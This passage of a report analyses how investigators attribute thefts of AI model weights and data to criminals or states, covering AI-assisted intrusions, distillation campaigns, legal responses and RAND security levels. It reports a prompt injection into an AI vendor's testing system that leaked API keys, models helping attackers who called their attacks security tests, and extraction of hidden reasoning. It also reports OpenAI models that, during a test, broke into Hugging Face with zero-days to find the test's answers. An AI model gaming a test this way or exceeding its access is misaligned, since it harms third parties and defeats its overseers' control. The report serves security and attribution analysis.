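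| Resale | Sells data, keys and access | Usually keeps what it takes | A private sale may leave no public trace |
| Interest in research documents | Takes them if somebody might pay | Looks for particular subjects and studies them | Extortion groups now steal AI research too |

Anthropic's September report has clear examples of both kinds of group. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each behaviour is. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took only hours to break into a software company and copy data in bulk. In another attack, a single stolen developer token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Affiliates also posted data stolen from a technology provider on a public website to make the provider pay.

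A Russian espionage group in the same report targeted fewer people and put more effort into each. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. To reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. It stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. When it copied people's WhatsApp conversations, it turned off read receipts so that they wouldn't notice.

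The two groups are much easier to tell apart by what they did after getting in than by their technical skill. Both used AI throughout their operations and stole large amounts of data, but one advertised a theft to get paid, while the other hid its thefts and studied what it had taken.

Criminals sometimes use methods that sound like espionage. The Silent Ransom Group, a gang that wants money and mainly targets law firms, sometimes sends a person to a victim's office to access its computers, according to the FBI. An AI company that found a stranger at an employee's desk might reasonably suspect a spy, even if the intruder worked for a gang like this one.

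Theft of research has also become a less reliable sign of state involvement. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports a finding by Google's threat-intelligence group that several extortion operations have stolen AI models, source code, prompts and related research. Such files were always valuable to states and commercial rivals, but extortionists now evidently expect AI companies to pay to keep them private.

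Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated criminal group, GTG-50020, that tried to reach an unreleased AI model. The group had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, and after one theft it tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data. It then turned to the AI industry and planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, causing the system to reveal the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group used similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

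GTG-50020's stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says they all failed. Anthropic is the only source for this and has an obvious interest in saying that nobody got in. Still, this is the best public evidence that a profit-seeking group has deliberately targeted an unreleased frontier model, since the Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview seems to have done it for fun. Investigators who knew only GTG-50020's goal might have suspected a state, but its earlier attempts to extort money or sell data make a criminal motive much more likely.

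### A worked example

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine clues like these. The rule updates a starting estimate according to how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose a developer finds that somebody has copied its weights. Before looking at other evidence, its investigators put the chance that a criminal group did it at 70 per cent and the chance that a state-linked group did it at 30 per cent. Suppose also that a criminal group would demand money in 60 per cent of such thefts and a state-linked group in 5 per cent. The numbers in this example are invented.

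If a demand arrives, the chance that the thieves are criminals becomes

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.42 / 0.435 = 97 per cent.

The table also shows what happens if no demand arrives, and if states send fake demands more often.

| What investigators see | Likelihood if criminal | Likelihood if state-linked | Chance of a criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransom demand | 0.6 | 0.05 | 97% |
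| Silence | 0.4 | 0.95 | 50% |
| A ransom demand, if states send one in 20% of thefts | 0.6 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Silence, under the same assumption | 0.4 | 0.8 | 54% |

A demand for payment is nearly conclusive evidence of a criminal group. When none arrives, investigators who initially leaned towards a criminal group can no longer say whether the thieves are criminal or state-linked. Silent thefts are also harder to attribute because the developer has no further messages, payment instructions or leaked samples to examine.

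A state might send a fake demand to make espionage look like ordinary crime, and a threatening email takes almost no effort to send. A real demand could also come from a state that wants money. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* links to a report that the FBI blames North Korea for a $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In the example, if 20 per cent of state-linked thefts came with a demand instead of 5 per cent, the probability that criminals were behind a theft with a demand would still be 88 per cent. Fake demands would change the result much only if states sent them nearly as often as criminals send real ones.

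An extortion demand counts as evidence only if the sender can show that they have the weights. The recent claims against Nvidia, for example, remain largely unverified.

Silence also means little at first. Suppose that only 10 per cent of criminal groups, and 1 per cent of state-linked ones, would make a demand within the first week. A week of silence would then lower the chance that the group is criminal only from 70 to 68 per cent. The 50 per cent figure applies once a demand would probably have arrived if one was coming, which could take months if the group first tries to sell the weights privately.

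The starting estimate matters a good deal. An investigator who thought that few criminals could copy terabytes from a well-defended laboratory might start with a 30 per cent chance that criminals were responsible. A demand for money would raise that to 84 per cent, so the two investigators would still mostly agree. If the thief made no demand, the first investigator would put the chance at 50 per cent and the second at 15. The example also leaves out hired hackers and commercial rivals, who might keep quiet without working for a state.

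### How AI weakens the old markers

After a silent theft, investigators could once have looked for clues in the attackers' skill. Suppose the thieves used a method that 50 per cent of state-linked groups could manage, but only 10 per cent of criminal groups. That would reduce the chance that a criminal group was responsible from 50 to 17 per cent. If AI lets 40 per cent of criminal groups use that method, the chance falls only to 44 per cent, so investigators learn very little from it.

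Anthropic says in its September report that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, and that intent is now a better way to tell criminal groups from state-linked ones.

One of its examples is a French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with a political cause, who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. This one person also built a search engine for exposing the private data of people linked to a political movement. Anthropic thinks a campaign on this scale would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

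Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and it chose this case because it was unusual. A broader set of cases supports the same conclusion. Among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, the highest-risk users stood out for how they coordinated AI across an attack, not for technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it might have missed the most careful ones.

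Skill is still some evidence of state involvement. None of the attacks in Anthropic's September report depended on a wholly new technique. A model can write malware for a criminal, but it can't supply a telephone company's cooperation or an agent recruited ten years ago. If a thief relied on either, a state would remain the likelier explanation. AI makes the most difference to attacks that need a lot of competent work but no special access, as many attacks on companies do.

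#### The Cairn intrusions

The attackers who used Cairn relied heavily on AI, so Unit 42 had to look beyond their technical ability to judge who they were. Cairn is an open-source program that gives an AI model a target and a goal, then lets it choose and carry out one action after another. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used a modified version for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and broke into or took data from 10 of them. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small team carried out all the operations.

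Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for purposes linked to China, although the tool and the number of targets could also have fitted a criminal or an ambitious student. Seven targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Human rights groups seldom have much money, so extortion does not easily explain why they were targeted. In one operation, somebody had given the AI a supplier's network addresses and shared passwords beforehand, which suggests earlier work on that target.

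Some of the evidence fits a criminal motive just as well. The attackers also reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union, and a criminal could sell those records. Moderate confidence seems about right for a case that rests so much on the choice of targets.

#### One tool, several kinds of user

The speed of an attack has also become an ambiguous clue. The Hacker News describes a financially motivated group that used several AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours, which fits the usual expectation that criminals work quickly. But state-linked groups can now download tools that work just as fast.

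ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework that connects AI agents to an outside language model and directs them through an attack. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and removed it in October because of widespread abuse, but copies still circulate. On 13 November the FBI warned that some attackers had used ARTEX to get from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

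Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, both cybercriminals and state-aligned hackers use the tool, but the wording it quotes refers only to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese report, notes that the alert names no government.

The claim itself is well supported, because other investigators have identified users of both kinds. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists them:

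| Who used ARTEX | Who identified them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | Microsoft | Attacked customers of the software company ConnectWise in October |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | CrowdStrike | Attacked organisations in 14 countries |
| A South Korean gang | South Korean police, who arrested seven suspects | Stole about 8.2 million records in attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX |

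The arrests are probably the strongest evidence here, because police can question suspects and search their computers. The identification of the two Chinese groups depends on the security firms' clusters.

Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with a state, although its seemingly indiscriminate targeting would have been easy to mistake for the work of criminals. The attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Infosecurity Magazine says they gained access to all of them, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the number refers to attempts. The security firm Huntress found that the attackers had compromised the systems of at least 162 customers.

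The amount of suspicious traffic is a poor guide when attackers use ARTEX, because the tool produces a lot of it whoever is using it. An attacker's language can also mislead investigators. The hacker who used ARTEX against South Korean banks spoke Chinese, but the FBI describes those attacks as financially motivated.

The choice of AI model is also weak evidence of nationality. Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. The FBI says this is because DeepSeek's Flash models are capable, cheap and will help if the user calls the attack a security test. Those advantages would appeal to criminals in any country.

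Stolen AI accounts can also mislead investigators, who may trace an attack to an account and find only the customer whose key the attacker stole. The hacktivist Anthropic described used only stolen keys for a month and rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the real owners' requests. The ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to a victim's keys once they had them, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

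### The evidence that AI leaves behind

Attackers who use AI have to tell it what they want, and investigators can sometimes read those instructions. Anthropic could describe GTG-50020's interest in an unreleased model largely because it could study how the actor used Claude. Logs from a hacked company might have shown only stolen keys and failed logins. If intent is the best remaining way to tell criminals from states, AI companies now hold some of the most useful evidence.

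Investigators occasionally get evidence from the attackers' own machines. In a case that Unit 42 published in July 2026, a hacker's AI agent accidentally started a file server in the hacker's home directory. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that this let the researchers read the configuration files and the hacker's instructions to the model. According to Unit 42, the hacker used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan and directed DeepSeek through Telegram messages. Few older intrusions left such a detailed record of the attacker's thinking. But even a complete chat log may not identify an employer, since a hacker has no need to tell the model who is paying.

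Attackers can prevent AI companies from monitoring their requests by running a model themselves. Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of setting up an open model inside cloud systems it had broken into. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could do the same with a much better model. Weight theft is hard to attribute, and it would also make later crimes harder to attribute.

### When the attacker is on nobody's list

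In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company found that an autonomous AI system had entered through a malicious dataset, gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. However, it did not know which model had powered the attack.

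The company suggested that somebody might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open model that had none. After days of speculation, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had done it during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, both with reduced safeguards. The models had been looking for the answers to the test.

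The usual markers would have been little help. The pace and number of actions resembled a criminal smash-and-grab, but the models also used zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, which investigators might associate with a well-funded state. They also went after data that a rival or an intelligence service might want. In the earlier example, investigators who heard nothing from the attacker would have put the chances of a criminal group and a state-linked one at 50 per cent each, and both explanations would have been wrong. Bayes' rule can't correct this mistake, because an explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Investigators now need to allow some chance that nobody ordered the attack.

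Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the company then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. Hugging Face could use its logs to work out what the intruder had done, but the public learned who was responsible only after OpenAI had investigated its own test.

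## What if the thief is neither clearly criminal nor clearly a state?

Investigators may find that a theft was partly the work of criminals and partly the work of a state. Some hackers spy for a government and also steal for themselves, and some companies break into networks and then look for a government customer. An employee can steal for personal gain and still help a foreign industry. A company can copy a competitor's model while its government knows and does not intervene. Each of these has happened, though not yet with the weights of an unreleased model.

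### State hackers who also steal for themselves

Security firms use the name APT41 for a Chinese hacking group that spies and steals money. In 2019 and 2020, US grand juries charged five Chinese men over intrusions at more than 100 companies and other organisations. Three of them worked for Chengdu 404, which presented itself as an ordinary network security company. According to the Justice Department, the hackers stole source code and business data and broke into foreign governments' networks, but they also used ransomware and made victims' computers mine cryptocurrency. Prosecutors also charged two Malaysian businessmen for profiting from break-ins at video game companies.

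The indictments contain little direct evidence that the Chinese government gave orders. One defendant had told an associate that his connections at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, would protect him unless something very big happened, but he may have been showing off. The security firm FireEye, which studied the group in 2019, found that its money-making attacks tended to happen late at night and early in the morning in China. FireEye thought the hackers were probably doing them outside their day jobs.

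A group like this could steal a model's weights, give one copy to an intelligence service and try to sell another. In the earlier worked example, a ransom demand made it 97 per cent likely that criminals were responsible, but the example allowed only two explanations. Suppose instead that investigators start with a 60 per cent chance of ordinary criminals, 25 per cent of state-linked hackers who steal only for the state, and 15 per cent of state-linked hackers who also steal for themselves. Suppose these groups would demand money in 60, 5 and 40 per cent of thefts. If a demand arrives, the chance that state-linked hackers are involved is

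(0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.4) = 17 per cent.

The numbers are again invented, but they show why a developer shouldn't rule out a state just because somebody has asked for money.

### Companies that hack for governments

In February 2024, somebody posted hundreds of internal files from the Chinese company i-Soon on GitHub. The files, which included contracts, product manuals and years of staff chat, described a private business that sold hacking tools and stolen data to the Chinese police, intelligence services and military. Its staff complained about their pay and worried about winning contracts. Another company, Chengdu 404, had sued i-Soon over a software contract.

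The US charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers in March 2025. According to the Justice Department, i-Soon carried out some intrusions at a ministry's request and others on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the data from the latter to at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus. It charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

When i-Soon hacked a target before it had a customer, it was a private company stealing for profit, and the state became involved only when an agency bought the data. An investigator who examined the victim's network before the sale could not have found evidence of it. Outsiders saw the later evidence only because the company's own documents leaked.

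### The Google engineer and the Chinese start-up

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* A 2025 indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000. They described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to build supercomputers for AI. As far as the charges show, the files contained no model weights, but the information in them could help a company train its own models.

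Ding was also looking for work and investors in China. Rongshu, a young technology company, offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

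Prosecutors charged Ding under two US laws for the same conduct. For theft of trade secrets, they had to prove that he meant to benefit somebody other than Google. For economic espionage, which carries a longer maximum sentence, they had to prove that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each.

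The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that a rational jury could not have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The dates may have mattered, because Ding applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government later in 2023, and the Zhisuan document, which promised a platform suited to China's "national conditions", dates from that November. Both are better evidence of his aims after the uploads than during them.

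On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

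On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus is a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That finding doesn't require a link to the Chinese government, so the department could impose sanctions even though the espionage case had failed. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

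### Rivals who train on a competitor's answers

The largest known campaigns by commercial rivals use distillation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cyber defence agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

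Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese laboratories that it had caught since February. Five are also on the agencies' list, counting Z.AI and Zhipu, its Chinese name, as one laboratory. Anthropic added Xiaomi and SenseTime and did not mention StepFun. It gave figures for five of the campaigns. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, taking "between May and July" to mean all three months.

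| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

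Either the campaigns have grown quickly or Anthropic has become better at finding them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported 16 million exchanges for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. Alibaba's total for three months was more than nine times as large.

Anthropic says that some of these exchanges began as requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. It says the companies secretly forwarded the requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and used such exchanges as training data. It also says that both companies recovered Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden, by saving the encoded reference to it that came with an answer, starting a new conversation and getting Claude to turn the reference back into text.

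Distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out, and American laboratories use it on their own models. The stronger complaint is about how the Chinese companies got access. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so these companies mostly used proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. Some of the people who steal keys from ordinary companies may therefore be working, through one or two intermediaries, for large technology firms.

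#### What the two accounts say about Beijing

The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as American intelligence analysts normally do, they meant a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. They gave no evidence for this judgement in the advisory and did not accuse the government of ordering the campaigns. Anthropic attributed its cases to specific laboratories with high confidence but did not claim that Beijing knew about or directed them.

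Some of Anthropic's findings make close government control less likely. Moonshot forwarded a request from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who wanted to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. DeepSeek forwarded work on a police database. A government supervising these campaigns closely is unlikely to have wanted such material sent to an American company.

Reuters found better evidence of general encouragement. Its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents found that Beijing promotes distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But promoting a common technique is different from approving the use of stolen payment cards for it. Chinese officials have known about the American complaints since at least July 2026, when US officials raised them at a meeting in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation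 as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

Other details in the advisory also call for caution. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek first released both models. DeepSeek later updated them, which may account for some of the discrepancy, but the dates are at least careless. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, in which it says Zhipu tried to distil Fable, though the agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks.

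#### How China and the companies replied

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal practice through which models learn from each other. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* that the ministry accused the US of double standards, saying American companies had themselves disclosed that they distil Chinese models extensively. The ministry also called the geographic restrictions in some American user agreements unfair, which is its closest answer to the complaint about fake accounts, since those accounts are a way around the restrictions.

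Moonshot declined to comment for AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. It had previously told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both the changes and distillation could have contributed. OpenAI has separately linked part of an effort to extract its models' reasoning to people associated with Moonshot, which is a weaker claim than blaming the company.

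#### What would be different before release

All the campaigns that Anthropic described targeted models already on sale. It has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. The methods in its report depend on the developer serving millions of customers it doesn't know. Moonshot could hide 5,380 fraudulent accounts among Anthropic's customers, but that many would be obvious in a restricted-access programme with a few dozen partners.

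A rival would instead have to use a partner's login, an insider or a contractor, and send few requests. Suppose one stolen account could send 1,000 requests a day without attracting attention. Matching the 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu would take more than nine years. A thief might need far fewer, because Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can improve a model significantly. But a model can be released and overtaken in a few months, so a rival with only one such account would have to choose its requests carefully.

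A rival could also look for answers that somebody else has collected. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. If a partner sent its requests to an unreleased model through an outside service that kept copies, a rival might be able to buy or steal those copies without contacting the model.

The legal position would also be clearer if someone used a stolen login to distil an unreleased model. That person would have no right to use the model, so prosecutors could charge unauthorised access without having to show that the distillation was theft. When a customer distils a model that is on sale, lawyers can end up arguing about whether the customer broke the terms of use.

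Distillation also wouldn't let a rival skip the long pretraining runs that give a model its basic abilities. The rival would need the weights to do that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that restrictions on distillation would mostly affect post-training, which refines a model's performance on particular tasks. Pretraining depends more on computing power.

### Would a criminal sell the weights to a state?

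An intelligence service has more use for a frontier model than most criminals do, and can more easily find the computers and engineers to run it. A gang with stolen weights might therefore sell them to a government. If so, defences that keep out criminals also close off one route by which a state could get the model.

The case of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, supports part of this argument. It stole data without a buyer lined up and then sold it to government agencies, so a market exists, at least in China and for ordinary data. In March 2025 the US also charged Zhou Shuai, whom it described as a data broker who sold stolen information, in some cases to customers with ties to the Chinese government. Both cases involve Chinese hackers who knew how to reach Chinese officials. A ransomware gang elsewhere might not know whom to contact, and would have to worry that the buyer was an undercover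 police officer.

Anthropic's report describes the closest equivalent to this trade in AI. Proxy services sell access to Claude, save their customers' conversations and sell them to laboratories. But the buyers the report identified are companies, and they are buying outputs rather than weights. Transcripts are easier to sell than weights because the seller can offer a small sample, which the buyer can check by reading.

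There is no public record of anyone selling a frontier model's weights to a government, or of a government looking for such a seller. That is weak evidence that neither has happened, because quiet thefts can go unreported.

Even if criminals would sell, the argument matters more for some states than for others. Suppose that in a given year a very capable state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model directly. A criminal group has a 5 per cent chance of stealing it, and a 20 per cent chance of then selling it to that state. If the thefts are independent, the state's total chance of getting the model is

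1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.20) = 10.9 per cent.

Stopping every criminal would reduce that only to 10 per cent. If a state with weaker hackers had a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the model directly, its total chance would be about 1.5 per cent, and stopping the criminals would remove two thirds of that. These figures are only illustrative, but defences against criminals probably help most in keeping a model from governments that have money and computers but lack first-rate hackers. They don't replace defences against the most capable intelligence services, which can steal a model themselves instead of buying it.

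### What the label changes

#### Whether the victim calls the government

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Cade Metz of the New York Times, who revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In this report's terms, the hacker stole algorithmic insights, or at least conversations about them, but no weights.

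OpenAI told its employees and board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. According to Metz, the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not consider the incident a national security threat, so they did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement.

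OpenAI may have been right that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government, but the FBI was much better placed to check. OpenAI did not ask the FBI, partly because it knew of no such ties. Even a private hacker could have sold the information to a foreign laboratory or government afterwards, as i-Soon did with other data.

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. It later dismissed him over what it called a leak of other information, and he said the dismissal was politically motivated. The disagreement about security was partly about what the incident showed. If one private individual could get in, a foreign intelligence service probably could too, so the intrusion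 was a reason to worry about states even if no state was behind it.

Newer reporting duties limit a developer's freedom to make this choice alone. The developer may also need to know more about the intruder before it pays a ransom, because a payment to a person or group under US sanctions can break the law even if the victim didn't know who would receive it.

#### Police, sanctions or diplomacy

In the US, the FBI investigates both ordinary cybercrime and foreign espionage, so a victim can call it without knowing which one it faces. But the classification affects how investigators respond. Police investigating a criminal gang usually want arrests and evidence they can use in court, whereas counterintelligence officers may prefer to watch an intruder for a while. Intelligence agencies may also be unwilling to reveal in court how they identified the intruder.

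Where the suspect lives can matter more than whether they are labelled a criminal or a state agent. Ding was in the US, so he went on trial. Malaysian police arrested the two businessmen in the APT41 case, but the five Chinese defendants remained out of reach, and China does not extradite its own citizens. Charging them still put some of the evidence on the public record and made it harder for them to travel.

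Governments can use sanctions when they can't arrest anybody, but they also weigh the effect on relations with the other country. In June, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a US government panel had approved adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, but that the Trump administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. The September advisory named six companies and recommended defences, but imposed no penalty.

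Each response requires different proof:

| Response | What somebody has to show about the theft | How it has applied so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for theft of trade secrets in the US | The thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner | The jury convicted Ding, who is appealing |
| Conviction for economic espionage in the US | The thief knew or intended that a foreign government, or something it controls, would benefit | The judge dismissed the charges against Ding, and prosecutors are appealing |
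| Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | A foreign person or company knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft that threatens US security or the economy | The State Department sanctioned five entities linked to Ding |
| Holding a state responsible under international law | The thief was part of the state, or acted on its instructions or under its direction or control | The agencies accuse Beijing only of knowing about the distillation campaigns |

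UDN's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施* names the law behind the Ding sanctions and all five of the entities.

#### When a state is legally responsible

The main rules on state responsibility come from articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for what its agencies do, including when an officer exceeds orders while acting in an official role. It is responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control. It also becomes responsible if it later acknowledges and adopts their conduct as its own.

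Courts have set a high standard for control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the US had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that it was responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia later proposed a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility.

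Under these rules, a state would be responsible if its intelligence officer paid a contractor to steal a particular model. It probably would not be responsible if an APT41 hacker stole one for private profit, even if the same hacker also worked for the state. If a state bought stolen weights from a gang, the purchase would be its own act but would not normally make it responsible for the earlier break-in. The term "state-linked" therefore covers much more than legal responsibility does, since it includes hackers whom a government merely shelters.

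By the same test, the distillation campaigns would not be acts of the Chinese state even if everything in the US advisory were true, because the state must control a company's conduct, not just know about it. The US could argue instead that China failed to stop harm it knew was coming from its territory. The International Court of Justice recognised a duty of this kind in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, but governments disagree about how far it applies to computer networks. They also disagree about whether stealing secrets from a private company breaks international law, since no general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime. In 2015 China and the US promised each other not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. That promise was political, so a government that breaks it faces diplomatic consequences but cannot be taken to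 court over it.

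## What protects the weights, and against which attackers?

Before any theft, a developer has to decide how capable a thief it wants to stop, because it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. RAND's security levels help with this decision because they rank defences according to the resources of the attackers they should stop. The ranking doesn't depend on the attackers' motives, which is useful because a developer can't know in advance whether the next thief will be a criminal, a spy or some mixture of the two.

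RAND lists 38 attack methods that could help somebody steal weights, in nine categories ranging from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a laboratory with excellent software could still lose a model to a bribed technician. Eight of the methods are probably beyond attackers at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. Skill also matters for more ordinary methods. RAND (2024) puts an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's software at under 20 per cent, and the most capable state's at over 80 per cent.

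| Measure | Level at which RAND brings it in | Whom it hinders most | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | SL1 as best effort, with managed keys from SL2 | Anyone who takes the file without the key | The thief also gets the key |
| Keeping few copies, all on monitored servers | SL2, stricter at SL3 | Outsiders looking for a badly guarded copy | Somebody makes a copy that nobody records |
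| Authorising few people | SL3 | Insiders, and outsiders with an employee's login | One of the few is the thief |
| Approval by more than one person | SL3 | Insiders acting alone | The second person colludes, or approves without checking |
| Insider-threat programme | SL3, stricter at SL4 | Insiders, and anyone trying to recruit them | The insider behaves normally until the theft |
| Hardened interfaces to the weights | SL3, with special hardware at SL4 | Insiders and intruders with stolen logins | The interface has a flaw |
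| Hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | Anyone copying weights over the network | The thief shrinks the file or carries it out of the building |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Intruders who control the server, and a cloud host's administrators | Somebody attacks the chip itself |
| Complete network isolation | SL5 | Remote attackers, including states | An insider, a supplier or a smuggled device gets past it |

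RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker could get through any one layer one time in five, two layers would let through 4 per cent of attempts and four layers 0.16 per cent. Those figures hold only if the layers are independent, and two layers that the same administrator can switch off effectively count as one.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

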